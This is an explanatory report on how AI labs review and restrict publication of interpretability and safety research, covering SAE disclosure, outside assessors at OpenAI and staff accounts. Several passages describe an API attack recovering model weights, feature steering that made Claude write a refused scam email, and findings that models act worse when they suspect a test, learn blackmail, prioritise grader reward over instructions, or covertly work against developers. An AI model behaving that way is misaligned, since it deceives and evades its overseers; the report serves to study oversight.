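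The API changes are weaker evidence than the withheld numbers. The attack could copy part of a model's weights, and any company would want to prevent that even if it didn't care who knew the width. OpenAI's request concerned only one number per model, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI was worried about competitors or attackers. Carlini and colleagues point out that companies usually give both reasons for this kind of secrecy, and report seeing no immediate practical consequences of learning the final layer.

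### Whether these facts are worth protecting

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta take the opposite view in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024). They discovered much the same weakness independently and, in the same month, published an estimate of about 4,096 for the width of a later version of gpt-3.5-turbo. They argue that knowing the width doesn't let a competitor rebuild the model or improve its own, and that customers could use the method to notice when a company changes a model without telling them.

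Finlayson and colleagues' estimate was less certain than the number OpenAI wanted to keep private. Their measurements pointed to a width between 4,600 and 4,650, but they assumed that faulty outputs had inflated the result and rounded down to 4,096 because designers traditionally choose powers of two. This reasoning is shaky, since babbage-002's width of 1,536 isn't a power of two. They inferred that the model probably used around 7 billion weights at a time, but conceded that the total could be far higher in a mixture-of-experts design.

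Guesses about Claude 3 Sonnet varied even more. In the LessWrong post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* and the replies to it, readers suggested three figures for its width. The last column shows how large Anthropic's 34-million-feature SAE would be in each case, at two bytes per weight:

| Basis for the guess | Width | Size of the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to Llama's 70-billion-weight model | About 8,200 | 1.1 terabytes |
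| Same design as GPT-3 | About 12,000 | 1.6 terabytes |
| Upper limit, from a betting market on the size of Claude 3 Opus | 30,000 | 4.0 terabytes |

The corresponding model sizes run from 70 billion to a trillion weights. Outsiders can therefore guess the width only roughly, while the SAE would give the exact figure. But that figure is probably of little use to a competitor that already trains large models and can run its own tests to choose a width. It would be more useful alongside the number of layers and the computing budget, which may be why labs leave out all three.

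A stronger argument is that such facts go stale. Carlini and colleagues could publish the widths of ada and babbage once OpenAI was phasing those models out, and a lab could likewise release a closed model's SAE after retiring the model. However, a newer model may reuse the old one's width or training data. For example, the smaller models that Gao and colleagues studied shared GPT-4's architecture and training setup. Templeton and colleagues reposted their paper in May 2026, long after Anthropic had released newer generations of Claude, and it still omits Sonnet's size, though they may not have revised the text.

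Retiring the old model also wouldn't make the SAE much more useful unless the lab released the model, shared stored activations or kept the model running for researchers.

A viewer that shows texts and labels without directions avoids the problem, but it limits what outsiders can check. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* took 22 safety-related features from Anthropic's one-million-feature SAE and looked for similar ones among the published features of its largest SAE. It found only seven, and concluded that SAEs don't find a consistent set of features. A commenter replied that Anthropic's published list wasn't exhaustive. The commenter was 80% confident that the full dictionary contained matches for at least some of the others, but outsiders couldn't check this without Anthropic's help.

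Remote access would let them test this. A researcher would send text to the lab's server and receive the names and strengths of the active features, while the SAE and the model stayed inside the company. Anthropic had already built much of the necessary software for its own staff. Templeton and colleagues credit coworkers with a basic server for running the SAE, displays of the features active on a prompt, and a tool for turning features up and down. Opening these to outsiders would require more security work.

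The server would also have to limit what it returned. A raw list of activations would immediately reveal the width, and the attack on OpenAI's API shows that outputs that seem harmless can together reveal a secret. Carlini and colleagues suggest defences such as adding noise, limiting the number of certain queries and watching for suspicious patterns. A lab could apply these more strictly to a few approved researchers than to millions of paying customers.

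Letting outsiders change features is riskier than letting them read features, because changing a feature can bypass a model's safeguards. When Templeton and colleagues set a feature for scam emails to ten times its normal maximum, Claude wrote a scam email that it would otherwise have refused to write. A server that let visitors change features would carry this risk even if it hid every detail of Claude's design.

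## The labs' stated rules for publication review

Outsiders could better judge a lab's decision to omit a model's size or withhold a dictionary if the lab had announced its rules beforehand. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each publicly described how they decide what to publish, but the statements are short, several are years old, and none is specific enough to predict whether a given interpretability paper would pass review. Much more detail is available about the outside assessors whom OpenAI agreed to let into the company in November 2026.

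### Anthropic weighs each release separately

Anthropic set out its general position in *Core Views on AI Safety* on 8 March 2023, dividing its research into three kinds. Capabilities research makes AI systems better at tasks in general. Alignment capabilities research develops ways to train them to be helpful, honest and harmless. Alignment science, which includes interpretability, is the study of whether such training has really worked. Anthropic wrote that it generally doesn't publish capabilities research because it doesn't want to speed up AI progress.

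Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who led its interpretability research, wrote in a LessWrong comment the same month that Anthropic doesn't regard any research area, including interpretability, as "blanket safe to publish". He said the company weighs each release's expected benefit for safety against the risk of advancing capabilities. Difficult cases go to a formal review for infohazards, meaning information that does harm by spreading. Olah did not discuss in detail what Anthropic considers safe to publish, because he thought doing so would be irresponsible.

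This kind of weighing is hard to do in advance. A reviewer of the induction heads research, for example, would have had to foresee that other people would use it in new model designs. Two careful reviewers could easily disagree, so how Anthropic settles hard cases matters a lot. Olah didn't say who sits on the review, whether it can block a paper, or how often it has done so.

Olah also didn't mention competition. Fourteen months later, Templeton and colleagues mentioned it when they explained why they were leaving out details of Claude 3 Sonnet. Perhaps Anthropic decides whether to publish a paper based on safety, and chooses which details to include based partly on competition. Anthropic may also have changed its approach between 2023 and 2024, or Olah may have described only the part of the process that his readers had asked about.

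Anthropic could say whether its criteria include commercial harm, who decides, and whether authors can appeal, without listing the findings it considers too dangerous to publish. Such a list would tell competitors where to look, which is a reasonable argument for keeping examples private. Forum users were still linking to Olah's comment in September 2024, which suggests that they hadn't found a fuller statement by then.

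### OpenAI added competition to its reasons

OpenAI made its best-known statement on publishing in its Charter of April 2018. At the time it published most of its AI research. It expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this in future, and sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. It didn't give competition as a reason for publishing less in the Charter. Interpretability usually counts as safety research, and OpenAI announces it as such, so the Charter suggests that OpenAI would publish more of it over time.

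Five years later, in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* of March 2023, OpenAI cited competition as well as the safety implications of large models as reasons for leaving out GPT-4's architecture, size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method. It didn't say which reason applied to which item. Competitors would want to know the training method, but details of the hardware seem much less dangerous, because a criminal would still need an enormous budget to use them.

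OpenAI also wrote that it planned to share more technical details with outside parties, who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. That would have been a useful check, because an adviser with no stake in OpenAI's sales could have said which omissions were really made for safety. The report gave no date for sharing the details and didn't name the advisers.

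Neither the Charter nor the GPT-4 report describes how OpenAI reviews papers by its staff. The Charter is a forecast, and the report explains only its own omissions about one model. Still, the report helps to interpret the later paper on GPT-4's features. Gao and colleagues gave no reason for omitting the model's width, but OpenAI had already said in the report that it was withholding details of GPT-4's architecture for competitive and safety reasons.

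### Google DeepMind has described its reviewers

DeepMind gave an unusually concrete account of its review in September 2022, shortly before it merged with another Google research group to become Google DeepMind. The post *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* described an Institutional Review Committee that met every two weeks to evaluate projects, papers and collaborations. Its rotating members included machine learning researchers, ethicists, engineers, and specialists in safety, security and policy. They could suggest that a team change or slow its work, or consult people outside the company.

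The post's main example was AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Before releasing it, the company consulted more than 30 outside experts on its benefits and risks, including biosecurity risks. It then released the code and a large database of predicted structures. AlphaFold is a good example of open release after a careful risk review, but it is a less useful guide to interpretability research on Gemini, because AlphaFold's predictions, unlike Gemini, weren't sold in competition with several other companies.

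Google DeepMind wrote in *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, a post from April 2025, that its internal Responsibility and Safety Council evaluates research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI principles. A second council, led by the company's co-founder Shane Legg, advises on the risks of very capable AI. These descriptions cover ethical and safety oversight, but not the rules behind any commercial delay, such as the six-month embargo that the press has reported.

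The lab's researchers have also practised responsible disclosure, which means warning a company about a flaw before publishing it. Carlini and colleagues, for example, waited 90 days. An advantage of a fixed period over a case-by-case decision is that everyone knows in advance when the paper can appear, and a company that is slow to fix its product can't hold the paper back indefinitely.

### A rule that outsiders can read

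Conjecture, a small AI safety company in London, published much more than this about its review when it released its full *Internal Infohazard Policy* in July 2022. The policy applies only to information that could speed up progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. It expressly excludes information that would merely damage the company's reputation. It gives five examples of what it presumes to be hazardous, beginning with code that trains networks faster. The least obvious is letting outsiders know that Conjecture is interested in a publicly known technique, because the interest alone might draw attention to it.

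Every project is secret, private or public:

- Only the people on a written list may know about a secret project.
- Named groups, which can include other organisations, may know about a private one.
- Staff may discuss a public project with anyone.

A named coordinator, at first the company's head, Connor Leahy, has access to everything. Any member of staff can ask for a new project to start as secret, and the coordinator must justify a refusal. Publication requires approval from a strong majority of trusted outsiders and from everyone on the project, so one cautious team member can hold up a paper.

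Conjecture used a calculation to justify keeping the lists small. If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that nobody leaks is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. If each has a 99% chance, it is only 74%.

If Conjecture hid a failed experiment because it was embarrassing, an employee could point to the sentence in its policy that rules this out. Nothing that Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind has published about its review of staff papers contains such a rule. But Conjecture's policy doesn't separate hazard from commercial advantage very well, since Conjecture would consider a faster way to train networks dangerous, and it would also be worth a lot of money. The policy is also too narrow for a large lab. It wouldn't cover a feature direction that switches off a model's refusals, which could help criminals without advancing capabilities.

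### The November 2026 agreements with outside assessors

In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with roughly the access of an employee. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a research paper published on 21 September, recommended continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and clear ways to escalate disputes. A day later, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI had published seven principles for outside assessors, one of which gave the company time to address findings before publication.

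In the negotiations that followed, both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (13 October 2026). They were concerned that the findings might reveal trade secrets. This is fairly direct evidence of a commercial motive for reviewing safety research, although the research came from outsiders.

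On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, which all test AI systems for dangerous behaviour, and the interpretability company Goodfire. It also set out protocols for settling disputes, talking to employees and allowing time before disclosure. Apollo and Transluce have each described their own terms:

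| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect problems such as deception |
| Time inside OpenAI | Four months, six people | Six weeks from early December |
| Planned publication | Two reports | One report |
| What OpenAI can ask to remove | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
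| What the assessor can't publish | Anything learned only from employees, unless OpenAI formally confirms it | Results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| What the assessor can say about the limits | How redactions affected its conclusions, and whether OpenAI refused to confirm something | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

Both groups write their own reports. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce has editorial control, accepts no payment, and will give an unredacted version of its report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI pays for computing and must approve the people Transluce sends.

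OpenAI receives Transluce's report before publication, but Transluce doesn't say how long OpenAI can hold it. OpenAI needs only a few days to read a report and mark the trade secrets. Repairing a dangerous flaw could take months, so a long delay is easier to defend in that case. Without a fixed limit, a report that reveals no flaws could be delayed just as long.

Disputes over redactions go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the committee. Transluce can also approach the committee directly. This is better than leaving the decision with the team whose work is being examined, and it provides the escalation route GovAI requested. The committee is independent of OpenAI's managers, but it is part of the organisation that controls the company. Transluce says OpenAI can "request" redactions, but doesn't explain what happens if Transluce refuses and nobody at OpenAI withdraws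 the request.

### Where the terms mix hazard with trade secrets

The agreements allow redactions to protect confidential information, but Apollo says OpenAI can't ask for one simply because a finding is unfavourable (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Transluce mentions no such condition, though its editorial control may have the same effect. Neither group describes a distinction between dangerous and commercially valuable information. The phrase "other non-public information" covers both, and read literally it could cover almost anything an assessor learns inside the company.

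Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Transluce treats a flaw as a security vulnerability if people widely agree that it is undesirable, attackers can use it to cause concrete harm soon, and a workable technical fix exists. Transluce would normally report such a flaw to the developer in advance. A general method for defeating a model's safeguards can qualify. Most problems with a model's behaviour don't, and Transluce handles them separately.

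Some invented findings about a released model show how far this test is from the redaction terms:

| Finding | Security vulnerability under Transluce's policy? | Could OpenAI ask to redact it? |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt that defeats all the safeguards, with a known fix | Yes | Yes |
| The number of layers in the model | No | Yes |
| The exact wording of a private test on which the model lied | Probably not | Yes |
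| The share of test questions on which it lied | No | Unclear under Transluce's terms; under Apollo's, not merely because the share is high |

Under the terms that Apollo and Transluce describe, readers will learn that something is missing and how much it matters to the conclusions, but not necessarily why it was redacted. If OpenAI had to give either hazard or commercial confidentiality as the reason for each redaction, the assessors could publish a count of each without revealing the redacted material, and readers would learn something about OpenAI's motives.

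Apollo's rule about conversations has a different purpose. If an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo can report this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds the gap in the system's logs. Asking for confirmation helps accuracy, because the engineer might have misremembered. But if there are no logs, OpenAI can also keep a true and embarrassing fact out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo may then say that OpenAI declined and that Apollo's conclusions are weaker as a result.

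The ban on publishing results about internal models affects Transluce most. The group will examine at least one model that OpenAI hasn't released, and the published report will include nothing about it. OpenAI could defend this on commercial or security grounds, since announcing an unreleased model's abilities helps competitors, and describing its weaknesses could help an attacker who had stolen it. But models often run inside a lab for months before release, and these assessments are meant specifically to address that period.

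### Goodfire's position

Goodfire's work is the closest to the subject of the earlier sections. OpenAI announced that Goodfire would embed interpretability researchers and use its own software to analyse the inside of OpenAI's models. The researchers will help monitor and debug training runs. This is much deeper access than outsiders get from a viewer or a paid service that returns only text, because Goodfire's staff can work with the activations of a closed model.

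OpenAI's own researchers will be the main readers of the results. OpenAI says that Goodfire will also publish "learnings and findings" as the project goes on, which is much looser than the promise of two reports from Apollo on methods, conclusions and limitations. A paper about a useful technique would satisfy it, even if Goodfire's most worrying discoveries about a particular model were never published.

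Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, and points to a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, but he is glad that OpenAI is getting more help with interpretability. A contractor can find a fault in a training run and get it fixed, which may do more for safety than a public report. But as independent evidence about OpenAI's models, the findings of an assessor that chooses its own questions deserve more weight. METR, for example, is to set its own priorities within the large training run it has agreed to examine.

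Goodfire is also unlikely to release a usable dictionary for an OpenAI model. Even one feature direction would reveal the model's width, and OpenAI could presumably treat the width as non-public information under terms like Transluce's. Feature names, example texts and general methods would be much easier to clear for publication.

### Access as a limit on what assessors can report

OpenAI can influence a report without editing it, by deciding what the assessors see. Its announcement promised access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. Transluce describes narrower access for itself. It gets a few models with their unedited written reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and documents arguing that the models are safe. It can ask for more,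 but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce says this is not comparable to an employee's access.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised employee-level access on 12 September. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and all four choices of assessor, but argues that it falls short of this promise. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, which he finds plausible, and didn't mention Altman's promise. He takes the omission as a sign that the company is retreating from the promise, though he hopes the pilot will lead to something broader.

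NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's assessors can freely discuss the work only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages, and said that talking to employees helps evaluators find what they have overlooked. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

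The disagreement sharpened within three weeks. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, had complained that OpenAI interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Researchers at Nightingale warned that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). If Apollo can see only one part of one model's training, it can't tell the public much about the rest, even if OpenAI redacts little.

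Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the group's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement. Meinke could therefore complain while the pilot was still going on. OpenAI's published statements give no comparable right to members of its own interpretability team who are unhappy with a publication decision.

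### Anthropic's pledge

Anthropic made its promise before OpenAI did. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) traces both promises to a call that month by AI company leaders to slow development, with embedded evaluators as the first step. The best available evidence of the terms Anthropic wants is press coverage. Reuters described Anthropic's part in the negotiations, and Radar Digital's summary of that story, *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), reports that Anthropic acknowledged that it approves the reports of new evaluators.

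A right of approval is stronger than OpenAI's right to request redactions, because a company that must approve a report can block all of it. The summary doesn't say whether Anthropic can refuse only on particular grounds or when an evaluator stops being new, so it's unclear how much stronger the right is. The requirement is consistent with Olah's account of how Anthropic reviews its own papers, in which no kind of research is exempt.

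Approval rules haven't kept every sensitive subject from the public. In November 2026 the evaluator METR published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research and development. According to NPR, it found a significant acceleration and caused concern about how close the leading companies are to AI that builds more powerful AI. The assessment would interest competitors, and it made Anthropic's work look more dangerous. Anthropic might also have welcomed its publication, because evidence that AI development is too fast supports the company's call to slow it down.

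## Has review tightened? Staff accounts, press reports and paper counts

In 2025, seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists told the Financial Times that publishing had become harder there, and the company acknowledged that its policy had changed. The evidence for OpenAI is a few accounts from former employees, and there is hardly any for Anthropic. None of the published accounts mentions an interpretability paper. Counts of published papers might show whether the labs are publishing less, but they leave out whatever a lab held back, and the two main counts end before the Financial Times report.

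### Google's review of sensitive topics in 2020

Google was in a public dispute over publication review two years before ChatGPT came out. In December 2020 Reuters reported that the company had added a review for "sensitive topics" that year (*Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research*). Researchers had to consult Google's legal, policy and public relations teams before working on subjects such as face analysis or the classification of people by race, gender or politics. In at least three cases, Google had asked authors not to present its technology in a negative light.

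Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, left the company the same month. Google had asked her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove Google employees' names from it. She said Google had fired her, and Google said it had accepted her resignation.

In these cases Google seems to have been protecting its reputation. Gebru's paper discussed risks such as bias and energy use. Publishing it posed little danger to the public and would have given competitors no technique to use. DeepMind had separate management in 2020, so the episode isn't direct evidence about its review. But Google Brain, the company's other large AI research group, was in the part of Google where the dispute took place, and it merged with DeepMind in April 2023.

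### The Financial Times investigation of Google DeepMind

The Financial Times published its investigation of DeepMind on 1 April 2025. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the newspaper's seven sources said that stricter vetting and more bureaucracy had made it harder to publish, and that this was meant to protect DeepMind's lead in AI. *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), which summarised the report, said that researchers now needed several approvals before publishing. DeepMind could also hold back a paper on generative AI for six months if it considered the work "strategic". In *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, Mora also describes this label as covering sensitive work.

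Some papers never came out. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* lists the kinds of work that ran into trouble, and Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models was among it. The last column of this table gives invented examples of interpretability papers that would fall under the same description:

| Kind of paper | What the scientists reported | Invented interpretability example |
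|---|---|---|
| Reveals a strategically valuable technique | Delay of up to six months | A much cheaper way to monitor activations |
| Contains sensitive information about Gemini | Delay or refusal | An SAE for Gemini |
| Compares Gemini unfavourably with a competitor | Delay or refusal | A test in which Gemini deceives users more often than Claude |
| Exposes a flaw in another company's model | Refusal in some cases, to avoid seeming hostile | A method for reading a secret from a competitor's model |

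A person close to DeepMind, whom the Financial Times also didn't name, disputed the last of these. The person said the lab doesn't block papers about security vulnerabilities and regularly publishes them after giving the affected company time to respond. The paper that recovered the widths of OpenAI's models (section 5) is an example. Both accounts can be true, since a lab may approve most such papers and still refuse one at an awkward time.

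In a general official reply, DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field. ITdaily reports that the company acknowledged the change in policy, which began with the 2023 merger. None of the replies reported in the press denies the embargo.

Many outlets carried the story, but they all repeat one investigation, so the repetition doesn't make it more reliable. The investigation had seven sources, a respectable number for a report of this kind. Three of them, all former employees, said DeepMind was reluctant to help competitors or expose Gemini's weaknesses. Former employees can speak more freely than current ones, but they may also have left angry, and one source told the newspaper that being unable to publish was "a career killer". The coverage doesn't include the number of papers DeepMind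 delayed or refused, so readers can't tell whether these were rare cases or a large part of the lab's work.

### An account from a named researcher

A month before the Financial Times report, Nicholas Carlini left Google DeepMind for Anthropic and explained why under his own name. Carlini studies the security of AI systems and led the paper on the widths of OpenAI's models. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) says that getting papers approved had become considerably harder over several years. He blames DeepMind's leadership but praises his colleagues and immediate managers.

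He had kept publishing throughout, but he writes that he managed it only by forcing his way through "regardless of what the rules say", and that outsiders might think from his output that he had no problem. A less stubborn or less eminent researcher would presumably have published less. Counting papers can't establish whether review was easy or he fought over every one.

Carlini also disagreed with the leadership about the tone of papers. He wants security research to be open by default, and papers to avoid both promotional language and lawyerly hedging. He keeps the details of his internal complaints private. Reviewers had probably asked for changes in wording as well as delays, which would resemble what Reuters reported about Google in 2020.

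His testimony is stronger than the anonymous accounts in that readers know who he is and can look at his work. But he was about to join a competitor, and he was describing security research. Papers in that field typically show how to attack a model, so reviewers have more reason to worry about them than about most studies of how a model does addition.

### Whether the rules reach interpretability

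It's unclear from coverage of the Financial Times report whether interpretability counts as strategic generative AI research. It could easily be classified either way. Interpretability usually counts as safety research, which labs say they want to share, but studying Gemini's activations also means studying Google's main AI product.

The Google DeepMind team's publications are the best evidence available. If the rules applied to the team in full, we would expect few papers about Gemini's weaknesses, and gaps of about six months. But the team has reported that Gemini sometimes behaves worse when it suspects a test, and that a model trained on Gemini's answers can pick up a tendency to blackmail. It has also published the rates at which its probes for Gemini miss cyberattacks, so reviewers have not refused everything unflattering.

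However, none of those publications ranks Gemini below a commercial competitor, the kind of comparison the scientists said DeepMind held back. The only outside model that matters much in the blackmail experiment is Olmo, an open research model that nobody would regard as a commercial threat. So the publications are evidence against a ban on embarrassing findings, but they are consistent with the narrower rule the newspaper described.

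The timing is less informative. The index of the team's progress updates has no entries between March and December 2025. A six-month embargo could produce such a gap, but so could a change of direction, and the team had just decided to give SAE research lower priority. It was also preparing Gemma Scope 2, a very large release. Testing for an embargo would require the date each paper was ready, which papers rarely include.

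The rules might instead affect which model the team chooses to study. A researcher who expects trouble over a paper on Gemini's features can do the same experiment on Gemma and publish without difficulty. Review would then have changed the research without blocking any papers. But the researcher would also have good scientific reasons to prefer Gemma, because other people can check the result, so outsiders would find it hard to tell why the researcher chose it.

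### Departures from Google DeepMind

If publication rules are driving researchers away, figures on hiring and departures should show it. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports figures from Zeki Data, a company that uses public information to track 20,900 research and engineering staff at ten companies. In the second quarter of 2023, Google DeepMind was hiring about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it was hiring about two. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, it made 49% of these hires in 2022–23, but only 18.6% three years later.

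Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, pointed out that this decline coincided with the tighter publication rules, and Zeki's researchers think the rules may have made the lab less attractive. But five current and former employees attributed the recent departures to cash offers from competitors, shares in companies about to go public, low morale and frustration with Google's position in the AI race. They didn't cite publication rules. One former engineer had a broader complaint, that people who had joined a research lab suddenly had to build products.

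The destinations don't show why people left either. Of those who left in the past year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Researchers who cared mainly about publishing might choose a university, or a lab with a better reputation for openness. These figures cover all research and engineering staff, and the interpretability team is a tiny part of them, so they are very weak evidence of why anyone would leave that team.

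### What former OpenAI employees have said about publishing

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence. He also thought the company's communications and lobbying departments had gained influence over decisions about what was appropriate to publish. Fortune (2024) asked OpenAI for comment and received no reply.

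Miles Brundage, who had advised OpenAI on its readiness for very capable AI, was more measured. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, from October 2024, he wrote that it had become hard to publish on all the topics that mattered to him. He considered some constraints reasonable in a company, but OpenAI's had become too much for him. His account deserves particular weight because he had helped write several versions of the company's publication policies and was not opposed to them. It also shows that OpenAI had written policies, although its public statements on publishing contain only general principles.

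Both men worked on policy and governance. A lobbying department has much more reason to care about a paper that recommends regulation than about one on the features of GPT-2. Interpretability researchers may therefore have had an easier time with review. OpenAI did publish its GPT-4 dictionary work that June, soon after the leaders of the team behind it had left.

### The dismissals of October 2026

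On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said publicly that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). The company denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

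The three replied on 8 October in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, describes three separate situations. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He says the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI gave him this reason only verbally.

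Balesni had been negotiating with people at other companies over commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, board members and senior executives knew about this work, and he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. When she no longer needed the account, she asked the IT department to remove it, but it didn't. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

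OpenAI hasn't answered these accounts in detail. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but it didn't connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face investigation. The three former employees deny being the source of a September article in The Information about OpenAI's Astra model, and say nobody at OpenAI raised with them a rumour about a shared board memo. Outsiders can't tell whose version is right without the evidence from the investigation. OpenAI may have facts it can't publish without exposing the information it wants to protect, and the former employees have a strong interest in presenting their conduct as ordinary.

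The dispute is mainly about contact with outsiders and only indirectly about publication. Neither side says it began with a paper. METR had already published its report on Hugging Face in late August, so if OpenAI did object to how Korbak dealt with METR, it didn't do so by blocking that report. Rules about conversation are also harder to follow than publication review, because an employee in a meeting has to decide immediately what to say, with no draft for a reviewer to check first. Korbak and colleagues write that OpenAI was still developing its internal policies during the Hugging Face investigation, which would make that decision harder.

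The dismissals could still affect papers. Researchers often show drafts to people at other organisations before publishing. The OpenAI team that studied GPT-4, for example, received comments on its manuscript from Trenton Bricken at Anthropic. An employee who has seen colleagues lose their jobs over sensitive information might keep a draft inside the company even if the rules allow sharing it. The paper might then come out on time but with mistakes that an outside reader would have caught.

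Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to narrow what outside assessors could do. OpenAI has not dropped METR, which it named among its four assessors on 16 November. The fear about narrower assessments looks better founded, given the complaints about access described in section 6. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues also asked for clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety groups. OpenAI's November protocols cover conversations with employees but require advance approval, which is stricter than they wanted.

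OpenAI has allowed unflattering safety results from work with outsiders to be published. Apollo Research mentions joint work showing that, as reinforcement learning progressed, models increasingly prioritised what the grader would reward over users' instructions, and could also put it ahead of the stated preferences of OpenAI's leaders. This suggests that OpenAI does not block every embarrassing paper, though this one concerns the models' behaviour and discloses little about their internals.

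### Few first-hand accounts from Anthropic

Very few people with first-hand knowledge of Anthropic's publication review have described it publicly. The most useful account is still Chris Olah's 2023 comment that hard cases go to a formal review. He was a co-founder explaining his company's policy, so he isn't an independent witness.

Just before he joined Anthropic, Carlini said he had spent more than 20 hours talking to people there, from founders to junior researchers, and had concluded that they shared his views on publishing security research. As he understood it, Anthropic publishes safety research because it believes safety shouldn't give one company an advantage, but keeps its work on training the best models and designing products private because it doesn't treat that work as research.

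Some interpretability research would fall on both sides of this division. Finding the training examples that make a model flatter its users, for instance, would matter for safety and also help any company improve its product. Carlini doesn't discuss such cases. He also had not yet submitted a paper at Anthropic, and he admitted that he had received assurances that other recruits might not get. He advised readers never to trust a company completely.

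The lack of complaints from former staff is weak evidence that review at Anthropic is lenient. According to Nolan, Anthropic hired 22 research and engineering staff for each one who left in 2025, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI. Most published complaints about review come from people who have left, so a lab with few departures will produce few complaints, however strict its review is.

### Paper counts and transparency scores

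*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) is the most relevant count of papers. The researchers collected safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted 80 of them into nine approaches, one of which is interpretability. They did not find interpretability to be neglected, which they defined as having few or no papers and little commercial reason for the companies to do more. The three approaches they identified as neglected were safety by design, the safety of several AI systems acting together, and the study of models that researchers have deliberately made to misbehave.

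A much larger count covers more organisations in less detail. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) classified 1,178 of 9,439 papers on generative AI, about one in eight, as research on safety and reliability. The papers dated from January 2020 to March 2025 and came from the three labs, Meta, Microsoft and six American universities. Companies had increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, and paid less attention to problems after release, such as bias.

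Stricter review could explain that change of subject, since a paper on bias in a product already on sale is more likely to worry a public relations department than one on a new training method. A change in researchers' interests could also explain it, because alignment became a much larger field in those years. The totals are consistent with either explanation, and neither study lists the papers that companies refused.

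Both counts stop too early to measure the effect of the reported embargo. Delaney's ends nine months before the Financial Times report, and Strauss's ends the day before it. If DeepMind's policy began to change with the 2023 merger, the later months may include some of the effect, but no clear date separates the months before the change from those after it.

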